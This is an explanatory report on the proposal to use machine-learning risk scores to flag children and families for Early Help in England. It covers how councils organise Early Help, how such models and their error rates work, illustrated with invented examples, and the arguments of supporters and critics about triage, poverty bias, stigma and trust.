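# Using machine learning to flag children and young people who may need Early Help in England

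## What Early Help is and what a predictive model would add

Early Help is the support that English councils and their partners offer to families whose difficulties are too much for a school or GP to handle alone but do not call for a social worker. It can mean a parenting course, a volunteer who visits once a week, advice on debt or housing, or one worker who coordinates several of these for the same household. Families normally choose whether to accept it. Researchers, companies and some councils have proposed adding a statistical model that uses council and school records to score each child and flag those whose families may need support. Staff would then decide what to do.

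People disagree about whether that would help. Much of the disagreement is about how English councils work, because such a model reproduces the pattern of council staff's past decisions.

### Who provides it and what a family gets

England has 153 councils with legal responsibility for children, and each organises Early Help in its own way. Wandsworth, Croydon and West Berkshire councils worked with the non-profit Social Finance on a study for the local government ministry, MHCLG (2020), and interviewed Early Help managers and data analysts across ten councils. They concluded that Early Help is more a way of coordinating services than a service itself. The council runs some of these services, pays charities to run others, and tells families about the rest.

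Croydon, for instance, ran Mellow Bumps, a group for pregnant women who felt anxious about the birth. West Berkshire paid for Home Start, whose volunteers make weekly visits to families with children under five, and pointed people fleeing domestic abuse to an outside specialist. The Isle of Wight contracted the charity Barnardo's to run its whole network of family centres. Croydon had about 150 staff, who worked with families as case workers and could bring in other services. Another council in the study had a team of seven, who mostly pointed families elsewhere.

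The name dates from 2011, when Eileen Munro, a professor reviewing child protection for the government, chose "early help" over "early intervention" because she thought it better conveyed working with families on changes they wanted themselves. This history comes from *What is early help?* (2022), a study by Research in Practice, which promotes the use of evidence in social care, for Ofsted, the national inspectorate of children's services.

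### Below social work, and without a duty of its own

Early Help sits between the services open to everyone, such as schools, health visitors and children's centres, and support for a "child in need". Section 17 of the Children Act 1989 defines a child in need, roughly, as one who is disabled or who is unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable standard of health or development without services. Councils have a general duty towards these children, and a social worker has traditionally led the work. The next level is child protection. Section 47 of the same Act obliges a council to investigate when it suspects that a child is suffering significant harm or is likely to, whether or not the parents agree. At the highest level, the council takes the child into care.

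Each area publishes its own scale of need so that a teacher or GP can judge which level a family is at. In Liverpool, for example, practitioners assess children against a "Levels of Need Framework", according to the local safeguarding partnership's procedures page *Multi agency working*.

Early Help has a weaker legal basis than the levels of support above it. Section 10 of the Children Act 2004 requires each council to arrange cooperation with partners, such as the police and the health service, to improve children's well-being, but it does not oblige anyone to provide a given amount of Early Help. Munro recommended an explicit duty to do so. Ministers accepted the principle but rejected the recommendation, arguing that section 10 was enough. According to Ofsted's study, the House of Commons Education Committee disagreed in 2012, and in 2015 inspectors reported that little had changed for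 many children because no such duty existed. In March 2026 the Department for Education confirmed, in *The Families First Partnership (FFP) Programme Guide* (2026), that the legal framework "is not currently changing". Councils therefore still largely choose how much Early Help to provide, and to whom.

Parents can refuse Early Help because no court order or statutory power requires them to accept it. However, agreeing to a service is separate from agreeing to the use of one's records. The Department for Education's guide allows agencies to share information about a family that has refused support, where they judge it necessary. Officials intend the department's planned *Statutory guidance for information sharing duty* to clear up long-standing confusion about how such sharing relates to consent, confidentiality and data protection. This matters for a predictive model because it may need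 a family's records long before anyone has asked whether the family wants help.

### One family's route to support

In an invented example, Dawn lives in a rented flat with Sam, who is thirteen, and Leah, who is six. Since Christmas, Sam has missed more school than he has attended. Dawn's employer has cut her hours, she owes two months' rent, and on bad mornings she does not get out of bed.

Sam's head of year notices the absences first. Absence is such a common first sign that the Department for Education regards live attendance data as one of the best early warnings of need. It wants councils to routinely assess the family of any pupil who misses more than half of school, faces barriers outside it and has no social worker. The school gives Leah a place at the breakfast club and phones home every morning, but a month later little has changed. The designated safeguarding lead, the member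 of staff in charge of child protection, asks Dawn whether she would like the council's help. Dawn says yes, and the lead makes a referral by sending the council a form.

The form arrives at what councils call the front door, the team that receives such requests. Somebody there triages it by looking up what the council already knows about the family, comparing the school's account with the local levels of need, and deciding where to send it. The Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS) collects figures on these decisions for its *Safeguarding Pressures* research. In the year to March 2024, there were more than three million "initial contacts" nationally, its term for any such request. The police made 32% of them and education 16%. Based on returns from 92 councils, ADCS estimates that staff passed 22% of contacts to children's social care and 14% to Early Help, answered 30%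 with advice or directions to another service, and took no further action on 23%. The remaining 11% went elsewhere.

The triage worker sends Dawn's family to Early Help. A family support worker visits, talks to Dawn, and then talks to Sam on his own. The worker finds out that Sam has been staying at home to look after his mother, which nobody at the school knew. The worker writes an assessment and proposes a debt adviser, a GP appointment for Dawn, a young carers' group for Sam, and a review in six weeks. Dawn can accept all of it, some of it or none. In ADCS's figures for 2023–24, only 45% of early help assessments led to support, while 14% led to information and advice only, 7% to a referral to social care and 8% to no support. Most of the rest ended with a handover to services open to everyone or with the closing of support already under way.

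A council could use a model before any referral by linking its attendance, exclusion, housing and social care records and scoring every child in the area once a month. Sam's score might rise in February, weeks before the safeguarding lead speaks to Dawn, and the school or the Early Help team would get an alert. A simple list of every pupil who is absent more than half the time would also have identified Sam, so the reason to use a model would be to find children whom such a list would miss.

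At triage, the score would appear next to the school's form. It would exist only for families whom somebody has already referred, so it could not identify children whom nobody has noticed. It could change the order in which staff read the forms, or prompt a worker to look again at a request that was likely to get no further action.

For planning, the council would add up the scores by neighbourhood, without anyone looking at Sam's individually, and use the totals to decide where to put next year's staff and family centres. The managers MHCLG's researchers interviewed wanted this kind of forecast, to show who would be in need "tomorrow" and where those families lived. They said the obstacles included trouble sharing information between services, poor data on need and too few analysts. Errors about individual children matter less here because some cancel out in the totals, but if the model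 consistently underestimated need in one neighbourhood, the council would still send staff to the wrong place.

### The same family in another council

Whether Dawn gets an offer depends heavily on where she lives. For *Early help and children's services*, Lucas and John Archard (2021) sent freedom of information requests to all 152 English councils in September 2017. Among those that answered, the share of under-18s in Early Help ranged from 0.33% in Richmond upon Thames to 7.8% in Barnsley, nearly 24 times as high. Richmond is much richer, which surely explains some of the gap. Some of it probably reflects differences in how councils record cases. Lucas and Archard found no common way of categorising referrals or needs, and a council that counts a brief phone call as a case will report more cases than one that does not. Only seven of 71 councils had more children in Early Help than children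 in need.

Those numbers are nine years old. *360,000 missed opportunities to support families earlier* (Hampson, 2026), a blog post for the charity Action for Children, reports newer ones from 137 councils, covering 2020 to 2025. The proportion of completed assessments of whether a child was in need that led to an Early Help referral ranged from 1% in some councils to 25% in others, although 93% of councils said they had a process for considering such a referral. Action for Children runs family services and campaigns for their funding, and "missed opportunities" is its own interpretation, since some of those families will have needed nothing more or turned the offer down. Those reasons do not as easily explain why the proportion varies so much between councils.

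The 2017 and 2026 ranges cannot show whether councils have grown more alike, because the 2017 range is a share of all children and the newer one covers only one route out of social work. National statistics cannot show this either, because the Department for Education only invites councils to submit child-level records on targeted early help. By contrast, all 153 councils sent in data for the 2025 edition of *Children in need*, the official statistics on the tier above. Individual councils do hold counts of early help cases. Devon County Council's *Early Help*, an answer to an information request, gives 4,863 children with an early help assessment in 2020–21, a pandemic year, then 6,175 the year after and 5,800 in 2023–24. The 27% rise in the first of those intervals illustrates how the flow of cases changes with circumstances and policy, even within one council.

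A model fitted to Barnsley's past decisions would tend to flag far more children than one fitted to Richmond's, even on the same children. Each would reproduce its council's judgment of how much difficulty warrants Early Help, so the difference would not mean that either model was malfunctioning.

### The move to Family Help

Councils are also merging targeted early help with support for children in need into one service, Family Help, under the Families First Partnership programme, for which the government has set aside £2.4 billion over three years. Targeted early help is the more intensive kind of Early Help, in which a family has a written plan and a named worker. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), the statutory guidance for everyone who works with children, now describes the two kinds of support as a single offer. Lighter community support, such as the help families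 can get by walking into a family hub, is not part of Family Help.

Under the changes set out in the department's programme guide, someone like Dawn would have one lead practitioner, who might be a social worker or come from another background such as family support. She would have one assessment and one plan, which staff would add to as things changed instead of starting again each time the family moved to a higher or lower level of support. If somebody feared that Sam was suffering significant harm, a separate team of social workers, police, health and education staff would take the child protection decisions while the lead practitioner kept the relationship with the family. Once a child has a child protection plan, the lead practitioner has to be a social worker.

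The Department for Education expects Family Help to be running everywhere by the end of March 2027, with each area publishing a new scale of need that no longer separates early help from child in need. Councils are moving at different speeds. In Hertfordshire County Council's *Hertfordshire's Families First Partnership Programme April update for partners*, officials expected the new service to be running by the end of 2026, but the plan still needed the council's approval. The department's *Delivering the children's social care reset* (2026) describes the period to 2029 as a time to embed and expand the reforms, and over the summer the department consulted on further changes to the guidance. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) warns that many of the changes will take time to produce results and that other reforms need the same council staff.

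Years of council records sort families into "early help" and "child in need", and a model fitted to those records will reproduce a boundary that front-door staff are being told to stop drawing under the reform. The distinction will remain in the data, since councils must still report each year on children they support under section 17. But triage decisions in 2027 will differ from those recorded in 2022, and a model could not match them until enough new records had built up.

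### How a model turns records into a flag

These models use supervised learning, which means fitting a rule to past cases whose outcome is already known. An analyst starts with a table in which each row is a child and the columns hold facts from before the decision, such as age, percentage of school missed, exclusions and earlier contacts with the council. Another column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should reproduce. The label might be 1 if triage staff sent the family to Early Help and 0 if they did not. Researchers have used triage decisions as labels with Leicestershire's records.

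A program then searches for the combination of the other columns that best matches the label. In the simplest case it gives each fact a weight, so that thirty missed days might add a lot to the total and a change of school a little. More complex methods let the effect of one fact depend on another. The analyst holds back some of the rows and tests the finished rule on them, because a rule can closely fit the cases used to build it but do badly on new ones.

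The model gives each new child a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance of the outcome only if someone has checked that about seven in ten children with that score did have it. The council picks a cut-off, say 0.5, and the model flags every child who scores above it.

The choice of label affects the result more than most of the technical choices do. Suppose Dawn had turned the plan down. If the label is "triage staff sent the family to Early Help", Sam goes into the table as a 1. If it is "the family received Early Help", he goes in as a 0, along with children who were never in any difficulty, and the program will treat his absences as slightly weaker evidence of need. If the school had never sent the form, he would be a 0 under both definitions. His circumstances are the same in every case, but a label records what people did about a child, and a model's test results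 measure how well it reproduces that record.

### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a council tests its model on 100 children whom schools have referred. Triage staff sent 20 of them to Early Help. At a cut-off of 0.5 the results, all invented, are these:

| | Sent to Early Help | Not sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Model does not flag | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

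The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false negative rate is the share of those same children whom the model misses, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged children who have the outcome, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The other ten flags are wrong when judged against what triage staff decided.

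Accuracy, the share of all children whom the model classifies correctly, is less useful than it sounds. The model is 85% accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the council lowers it to 0.3, the model might flag 45 children, 18 of them correctly. Recall rises to 90%, with only two children missed, but precision falls to 40%, and staff have 27 wrong flags to look into instead of ten. The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to miss a child compared with troubling a family unnecessarily, and on how many flags staff have time to read, so no statistical test can pick it.

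The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. Pairing each of the 20 children who had the outcome with each of the 80 who did not gives 1,600 pairs. If the child with the outcome has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly would give 1.

The AUC takes no account of the base rate, which matters when a council decides where to use a model. Suppose the council takes the same model out of triage and runs it on 2,000 ordinary pupils, of whom 40 (2%) would go on to Early Help. Assume, generously, that it separates them just as well as before, catching 75% of the children with the outcome and wrongly flagging one in eight of the others. It flags 30 of the 40, along with 245 of the remaining 1,960. The AUC is still 0.85 and recall is still 75%, but precision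 has dropped from 60% to 11%. For every child flagged correctly, staff would contact about eight families whom nobody would otherwise have sent to Early Help.

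## The case for using models to support triage

Supporters argue that the front-door team receives more requests than it can read properly, so some families who need support go without it, and which ones depends partly on who opens the form. The council also holds records of missed school, exclusions and unpaid rent that no single worker sees together. A program could check all of these records for every child. Staff who acted on its flags could offer help sooner, and as a result, they argue, some families would not need a social worker and some children would not go into care.

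*Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) makes most of this argument for Leicestershire, where university researchers and county council staff built models from the council's triage records. It describes children's services as "chronically overstretched".

### Whether caseloads are rising

As evidence of pressure, Lima Neto and colleagues cited 650,270 referrals to children's social care in the year to March 2022, up 8.8% on the year before, and 404,310 children in need, up 4.1%. Both figures have since fallen. The official series, *Children in need*, runs as follows:

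| Year to March | Referrals | Children in need at 31 March | Children in need per 10,000 children | Section 47 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 642,980 | 389,260 | 330.1 | 201,000 |
| 2021 | 597,760 | 388,490 | 329.6 | 198,790 |
| 2022 | 650,270 | 404,310 | 343.7 | 217,800 |
| 2025 | 632,830 | 402,400 | 330.3 | 230,590 |

The jump in 2022 was largely a recovery. School referrals had dropped by 35,800 the year before, while many pupils were at home, and they rose again once the restrictions ended, as the Leicestershire researchers noted. The rate of children in need is now about where it was in 2013, and councils received more referrals in 2014 than in any year since. Referrals have not kept climbing, so a continuing rise is not a valid argument for using a model.

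The work behind each referral has grown, though. Councils completed 18% more assessments in 2025 than in 2015, on almost the same number of referrals. Section 47 enquiries, the investigations into suspected significant harm, reached a record in 2025. Yet for every 100 of them, councils held only 31 initial child protection conferences, the meetings that decide whether a child needs a protection plan, down from nearly 50 in 2013. Social workers concluded that the child was not in need in 30.8% of referrals, about 195,000 in a year and the highest share since the series began. The typical assessment takes 33 days. These figures support the case for triage models better than those in the Leicestershire study, because they suggest that social workers spend a good deal of effort on families who turn out not to need them. Some of that effort is unavoidable, because someone has to assess a family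 to find out whether it needs a social worker.

Referral counts also miss much of the work at the front door. Government statisticians say councils increasingly send some families to Early Help before their cases count as referrals. ADCS estimated that there were three million initial contacts in 2023–24, nearly five for every referral. In response to an information request, Wigan Council reported 17,147 contacts in 2023–24 and 18,449 in the twelve months to January 2026, a rise of 7.6%. One council's figures over two years are thin evidence, but they count the contacts that a triage model would work on.

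### The 360,000 missed chances

In an analysis for Action for Children, Hampson estimates that councils in England missed about 360,000 chances to offer Early Help between 2020 and 2025. A missed chance is a case that closed after a social worker's assessment without a referral to Early Help, and was followed by a new referral to social care within twelve months. The charity asked councils what happened after social workers assessed a child and closed the case, and the replies covered 2.2 million assessments. In 88% of the closed cases, nobody referred the family to Early Help, and more than one in five of those children were referred to social care again within a year. Hampson then used national counts of referrals and assessments to scale the result up to the whole of England. The total averages 72,000 missed chances a year, about one for every nine assessments that councils complete, compared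 with 64,000 a year in the charity's previous analysis, for 2015 to 2020.

The method assumes that Early Help would have kept those families from coming back. Hampson gives no return rate for the families who did get an Early Help referral, so there is nothing to compare the one in five with. Nationally, 22.6% of referrals in 2025 were re-referrals, so a return rate of one in five looks fairly ordinary. Some of the families will also have found help that no council recorded, from a school or a local charity.

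It matters more to the case for models that the council already knew every one of these children. Somebody had referred them and a social worker had assessed them, so a search of school records would not have newly identified any of them. If the social worker forgot about Early Help, a prompt on the case-closing form would be a cheaper fix than a model, but if no place was available, neither would help.

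An article in The MJ, a magazine for people who run councils, favours the shortage explanation. Written by someone at one of the charities that analyse children's services spending each year, it blames rising demand and reduced capacity after more than a decade of falling funding, and explicitly does not blame councils or their staff. The spending figures fit this explanation. The National Children's Bureau's *Cost of children’s social care at record high* reports that councils spent a record £14.7 billion on children's services in 2024–25, but spending on early help was 40% lower than in 2011. Smaller council budgets explain only part of that fall. The Institute for Government calculates that core spending power in 2024–25 was 5.4% below its 2010–11 level in real terms, while children's social care took a growing share of what was left. As many as 1,000 children's centres and 750 youth centres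 have closed since 2010–11, according to a spending report hosted by the NSPCC.

Spending may already have started to rise. Action for Children says its latest spending data are from before the government's new funding took effect. In an answer to MPs on Parallel Parliament's *Children's Social Care Independent Review* page, the government said it had more than doubled its direct investment in prevention in 2025–26, and that the £523 million a year for the Families First Partnership would continue to 2028–29. Nobody yet knows how many extra places that will fund.

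So the 360,000 figure is fairly good evidence that councils do not offer Early Help to many families they have already assessed, but poor evidence that they cannot spot who needs it. Supporters can still reply that scarcity makes choosing well more important. If there are forty places for a hundred families, a better order of priority helps. A shortage of money also does not obviously explain why councils differ so much in how often they refer assessed families to Early Help. But when the number of places is fixed, moving one family up the list moves another down, so the case for using a model depends on it ranking families better than staff do.

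### What one worker can see

Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who build such tools abroad, have made the argument about scattered records most fully. Vaithianathan is a health economist at Auckland University of Technology, and Putnam-Hornstein is a professor of social work at the University of North Carolina. They have worked with child protection agencies in several American states, and they made their case in a webinar for CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, published as *Can AI improve decision-making and outcomes*.

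Their main example is Los Angeles County, where a supervisor may oversee 20 to 40 open investigations of suspected abuse or neglect and depends heavily on what each caseworker reports. Every night a program scores the new investigations, using hundreds of facts from child protection records that go back to 1998. It then emails supervisors about the roughly one in ten that look most serious. The county's head of child welfare had asked for something like this after a child's death, telling Putnam-Hornstein he was tired of finding the missed information only once a child had died.

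Putnam-Hornstein believes that most harm to children happens because staff cannot get through all the data they are expected to hold in their heads, not mainly because of poor training. One supervisor said it had taken 41 clicks to read the family history that the tool brings up in one click. Vaithianathan adds that people make worse decisions when they have too much information, because they fall back on shortcuts and each settle on a different five facts. Case notes are also inconsistent, and when two workers visit the same home, one may record signs of drug use while the other records none. Vaithianathan also says that independent randomised trials found smaller racial disparities in decisions when workers used the tools, because workers could see that most Black families scored as low risk.

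Most of the evidence of inconsistent decisions in England concerns differences between councils, and a model trained on one council's decisions would preserve those. It could do more to reduce differences between colleagues at the same front door, because fitting it to thousands of decisions by many workers averages out their individual quirks, but it would keep any bias the workers share.

Rent arrears are the usual example in England of a signal that staff overlook. Lima Neto and colleagues cite them as something a social worker may not know about but a model could combine with school attendance. Their own data covered education, basic details such as age, and an index of local income deprivation, but not rent, so their study does not show whether housing records would help. The Los Angeles model gives this part of the argument little support either, because it uses only child protection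 records. Putnam-Hornstein says that adding data from other services does not always improve accuracy.

Joanna Redden, who studies government algorithms at Western University in Canada and spoke at the same webinar, pointed out that an agency can show the records on one screen without a score. Manchester had such a database when her team studied it. The database held only facts that staff could legally share, and it saved them from phoning other agencies in a crisis. Putnam-Hornstein replied that some workers do not want police or health data without help in using it, since a criminal record can become a liability if they have no guidance on how much weight to give it. Vaithianathan prefers to give workers a score and a few selected facts as a starting point for questions.

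The 41 clicks are a reason to use Redden's screen. They are a reason to use a score only if staff who can see the history would still choose the wrong cases. The Los Angeles supervisors received the alert and the history together, so the fall of more than 20% in deaths and near-deaths that Putnam-Hornstein reports in the three pilot offices does not show whether the alert adds anything to the history.

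The Los Angeles tool also serves a different purpose from Early Help triage. Supervisors there use it to decide which open investigations into possible abuse need more of their time, while an English front door mostly decides which service, if any, to offer. Vaithianathan describes the technology as suited to specific problems, not all purposes. American agencies also already had risk forms, often on paper, that staff hated filling in, so staff welcomed an automatic score. Vaithianathan accepts that British councils without such forms may be less ready for such a score.

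### The suppliers' version

techUK, the trade association for more than 1,200 technology companies, made a similar argument in its response to a Department for Education call for evidence on AI in children's social care. Its members sell these systems to councils, so they gain if councils accept it. The association argues that social care, health, education and the police each hold part of a child's story under different rules, so that nobody has the whole of it, and that in many cases where a child came to harm the relevant information existed but had not reached the right people. In its view most of the technology already exists, and councils lack the skill and the clear rules to buy it. It wants councils to give less weight to the lowest price, and it opposes regulation as strict as that for medical devices. Both would suit its members.

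techUK's concessions are more informative because they run against its interest. It accepts that historic records reflect how the care system has made decisions and are not an objective measure of need, and that there is little evidence of what AI does for children and families. It also regards automated decisions in this field as inappropriate. Most of the tools it describes let staff query case records in ordinary language, summarise files or transcribe meetings. These tools are not predictive, and a council could buy any of them without scoring children.

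In the British case that Redden's team examined in its research on cancelled systems, councils had lost about a third of their budgets, and companies were marketing predictive tools to them as a way to cope. The councils had little time or expertise to test the companies' claims. The pressure that makes these tools attractive to councils also makes it harder for them to check whether the tools work.

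### Whether earlier help pays for itself

Finally, supporters argue that a few months of visits from a family support worker looks cheap compared with the cost of care. NCB puts the average cost of a child in care at more than £100,000 a year, 30% higher than five years earlier. The number of children in care in England has grown by about a quarter since 2011, while the child population grew by 7%. There were 82,910 children in care at the end of March 2026, up 1% from a year earlier, according to Social Care Today's *‘Stark’ figures show 82,910 children in care in England* (2026).

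The comparison also depends on how many families must get support to keep one child out of care. Suppose Early Help costs £4,000 a family, which is an invented figure. It would then pay for itself if it prevented one year in care for every 25 families. But only 69 in every 10,000 children are in care. If children in Early Help families were five times as likely as the average child to be in care, that would still be only about one in 29, so the support would not pay for itself even if it prevented a year in care for each of those children. The result is better if a child would have spent several years in care, or if the council also saves on assessments and investigations. It is worse for a model, because the savings count only for families whom staff would not have helped anyway, and they must also cover the cost of checking wrong flags. Early Help may still be worth paying for because it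 makes family life better, but the high cost of care cannot by itself justify a flagging tool.

Lima Neto and colleagues say only that finding unreferred families and acting on their needs "would be expected to" reduce the need for more intensive support later. They did not follow any families to see whether it did.

### Second opinion, search or planning

Supporters propose three uses for a model, and the case is stronger for some than for others. Of these, Lima Neto and colleagues currently recommend using it as a second opinion at triage, with its output shown beside the referral notes. They hope this would also make staff more confident about using AI.

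A model's second opinion can affect a triage decision only when it differs from the worker's. Because the Leicestershire models learned from past triage decisions, a difference means that the worker has departed from what colleagues usually did with similar records. Sometimes the worker has made a mistake and the prompt is useful, but at other times the worker knows something that no school record contains, such as that a grandmother has just moved in to help. The Los Angeles model predicts harm to the child rather than staff decisions, so in principle it can detect a danger that staff as a group underrate. A model trained on triage decisions has no comparable way to do this. Leicestershire's staff turned away only about a tenth of the children in the data. A third got intensive support, and the rest got lighter help, such as holiday activities or directions to another organisation. A second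 opinion there would mostly be about how much help to offer.

Using a model as a second opinion does not save time, even though the supporters' case starts from a shortage of it. The worker has to read the score as well as the form. A model saves time only if staff spend less of it on families with low scores. Los Angeles is testing a version of this. When its model suggests that a family is unlikely to come back, a team meets to consider passing the family to a community organisation. English councils might be tempted to try something similar with the 195,000 referrals a year that end in a finding of no need. That would be riskier than the use the Leicestershire researchers recommend, because a wrongly low score would take attention away from a child who needs it.

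Lima Neto and colleagues describe searching for children whom nobody has referred as a future possibility. They count 23,420 young people in the county who were never referred, and they call this group a blind spot in their study because some of them possibly should have been. The figure doesn't measure how many needed help, but a model could add most for this group because triage workers never see these children's names. However, the researchers built their models only from the records of children already referred, and precision drops sharply when a model moves from a referred group to ordinary pupils. The researchers say that such a search would need careful thought about how it fitted into the existing referral process. They rule out letting AI drive referrals or the allocation of support, "certainly at this stage".

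The case for triage does not extend to planning, which is the use that managers in the MHCLG study wanted. A council may not need a score for each child to forecast need by neighbourhood. Adding up individual scores from a model like Leicestershire's would also overcount cases because, as the researchers acknowledge, they modelled each young person separately, whereas Early Help goes to the whole household. Sam and Leah would count as two cases in the forecast, though one worker would visit them both.

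## The case against flagging families by model

Opponents of these tools object mainly to scoring named families, and less to forecasts for whole areas. In *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work*, Kerr (2023), a lecturer at Leeds Beckett University, accepts that analysing social data can guide large-scale decisions, though with some risk. But Kerr sees a decision about one family as mostly an ethical matter that depends on the family's circumstances and the worker's empathy.

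The critics' arguments are largely independent of one another. A far more accurate model would resolve some of them but not affect others.

### Judging one family by others like it

Even a carefully checked score describes a group. If a child scores 0.6, then 60 in every 100 similar children had the outcome, but the score cannot show whether this child is more like those 60 or the other 40.

In 2018, the social work specialists Keddell and Stanley argued against a tool that Hackney council in London was testing to pick out families for early support. They said that law and fairness require decision-makers to treat people as individuals, and that nobody should be held responsible for being statistically similar to others.

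The records also lack much of what someone visiting the family would notice. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, gives the example of a form with a yes/no box for drug use, which records a parent who sometimes smokes cannabis once the children are asleep in the same way as a parent who injects heroin several times a day. Munro adds that the tools do not assess a family's strengths. Redden (2020), in *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare*, argues that a model that looks for patterns among children at risk does not capture the benefit of an after-school club or the harm when a council closes it.

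Models also flag families wrongly, and a larger share of their flags are wrong when the problem they predict is rare. Munro imagines a tool that detects 90% of abusive families and correctly clears 80% of the others. It is wrong about two-thirds of the families it flags if one family in ten is abusive, and about a quarter if four in ten are.

Some real tools have done worse. Keddell and Stanley cite one from New Zealand where 75% of the families in the highest-risk tenth had no findings against them over five years. Redden cites a 2017 assessment of a Los Angeles model that found 96% of its alerts were false. Those tools were built to predict harm to children, which is rare. Early Help triage is an easier problem because need is common among referred children, and Leicestershire's staff offered most of them some kind of help.

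Supporters can reply that triage workers also judge families by comparing them with others. An experienced worker who reads about Sam's absences thinks of other boys who stopped going to school. Munro herself accepts that professionals often disagree about whether a child is being maltreated and which cases to investigate. *Machine learning in children's social care* (Dorobantu, 2022) lists greater consistency between social workers among the advantages of a model. Offering Dawn debt advice also does not hold her responsible for anything. Keddell and Stanley concede that using predictions to offer voluntary services is "relatively benign" compared with using them in child protection.

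That concession makes the argument much weaker for Early Help. The argument is weaker still when the score is only a second opinion, because the worker can still phone the school and learn something that changes their assessment. It becomes stronger again if workers stop phoning. Munro thinks this is a real danger, because people tend to trust a computer's results too much and a worker who overrules a score and turns out to be wrong will struggle to justify the decision.

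A much more accurate model would remove most of the remaining objection to flagging families. If 95 of every 100 flagged families turned out to want support, few people would object to a phone call just because a statistical pattern prompted it. The objection would still apply to decisions imposed on a family, such as taking a child into care.

### When poverty looks like risk

Councils hold many more records on families who live in council housing, claim benefits and see a youth worker than on families who pay their own rent and hire their own therapist. Keddell and Stanley argue that any model built on such records will have too much data on poor families and too little on others, and so will tend to treat signs of poverty as signs of danger.

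The best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Redden cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that a quarter of the tool's variables directly measured poverty. Eubanks also pointed out that three-quarters of American child protection investigations concern neglect, which is subjective and hard to separate from poverty. Researchers who examined a proposed New Zealand model likewise found that it gave a lot of weight to how long a parent had spent on benefits.

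Redden adds that the process can reinforce bias. If the people who report families have class or racial biases, those biases enter the records, the model learns them, and its scores influence the next round of decisions. Whether English models make more mistakes about some groups than others has to be measured.

Early Help, though, is partly meant to help families in poverty. Dawn's rent arrears are a good reason to offer her a debt adviser, and a model that ignored them would be worse at identifying families who need help. The bias matters more when the same score leads staff to suspect her as a parent, or when a child in a comfortable home needs help but has no records that show it.

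Supporters can also argue that unaided triage profiles families too, and is harder to check. When a worker reads "rent arrears" on a form, nobody can later establish how much that affected the decision. With a model, an analyst can remove the variable, rerun the scores and compare the results. The critics' own evidence supports this, because Eubanks could find the poverty variables only because Allegheny County let her study its system. New Zealand's government also opened its model to researchers, and after further research decided not to introduce it.

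But the reply depends on someone doing the checks. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 5,393 records for empirical research on predictive analytics in children's services and found 37 studies that met their criteria. They then looked for opacity, scale and damage, using a framework from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of such systems.

Most of the models lacked transparency, and the studies gave limited information about how developers had built them or how often they were wrong. Researchers rarely examined whether a model was biased or what harm a wrong flag did. Many still expected the tools to spread quickly as agencies linked more data.

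This was a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject and does not measure how biased any particular tool is. O'Neil's framework also focuses on harms, and a missing error rate is not evidence of a high one. Still, the review seriously weakens the claim that models are easier to check than people. Models could be easier to check, but on this evidence the people who build and study them mostly have not reported the checks.

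English councils have also made it hard for outsiders to see how their systems work. Munro distinguishes systems that their owners keep secret from those that only programmers can read and those too complex for anybody to follow. Xantura, the company behind Hackney's tool, argued that publishing details might harm its commercial interests and prejudice work with families. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites a study that identified 53 British councils using predictive systems in child and family welfare. Yet when the Department for Education opened its call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care*, in March 2026, officials wrote that they had limited information on how councils used AI in practice.

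Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because accuracy here means agreement with the label. Munro cites an estimate that only about 10% of child maltreatment in England gets reported, and the reported cases over-represent poorer families and ethnic minorities. A model that predicted those reports perfectly would reproduce the imbalance. Answering the objection would require a label that recorded need among families no agency had noticed, and no English council has such a record for all its children.

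### A mark that the family did not ask for

Dawn agreed to the school's referral. If the council had instead found Sam through a monthly search of its records, somebody there would have had her name on a list before she had agreed to anything. Critics argue that being on the list can do harm whatever the council intends.

Even accurate records can harm children. Munro gives an example from an English trial of a national database of all children, which showed the services each child was in contact with. One head teacher used it to look up applicants to the school and turned away everyone who had ever been known to children's social care. This was illegal, but the children still lost their places.

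Redden compares such flags to the Gangs Matrix, the Metropolitan Police's database of suspected gang members. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the label could follow young people into school, housing and the search for work. Redden asks whether anyone would correct the record of a parent who had turned their life around, and whether that parent would know it needed correcting. The comparison is a little strained, since a note that a child may need a young carers' group is much milder than a police suspicion. But families may not see it that way, because many people associate any contact with children's services with losing their children.

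Keddell and Stanley also think a family's refusal of help would "probably" count against it the next time the model runs. They give no evidence that Hackney's tool worked like this, and a council could leave refusals out of the data.

In 2018 Steve Liddicott, then head of service for children and young people at Hackney, defended flagging in an interview with Community Care, a magazine for social workers. He said a flag did not necessarily mean sending a social worker. If an agency was already in touch with the family, the council might just tell that agency about other areas in which the family could need support.

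Referrals also carry stigma. Many come from the police, often regardless of the family's wishes, and the council keeps a record of them. Showing a score beside an existing referral therefore adds little stigma, but screening every pupil adds much more, because many of the families it flags would otherwise have no referral on record, and most of the flags will be wrong unless the model is extremely good.

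Better accuracy would reduce the number of families flagged by mistake, but it would not help those flagged correctly. They would still have the flag on their records and reason to fear how the next head teacher would treat them. Strict limits on who can see a flag, and a date for deleting it, would protect them better.

### Profiling people whose trust the service needs

Early Help works only if families let someone in and talk honestly. Sam told the support worker that he was staying at home to look after his mother, and no database held that information. Munro notes that most approaches to child protection depend on this kind of relationship. If parents learn that the council has been secretly analysing their records, the argument goes, some of them will say less or stay away, so the service will lose families it was trying to reach.

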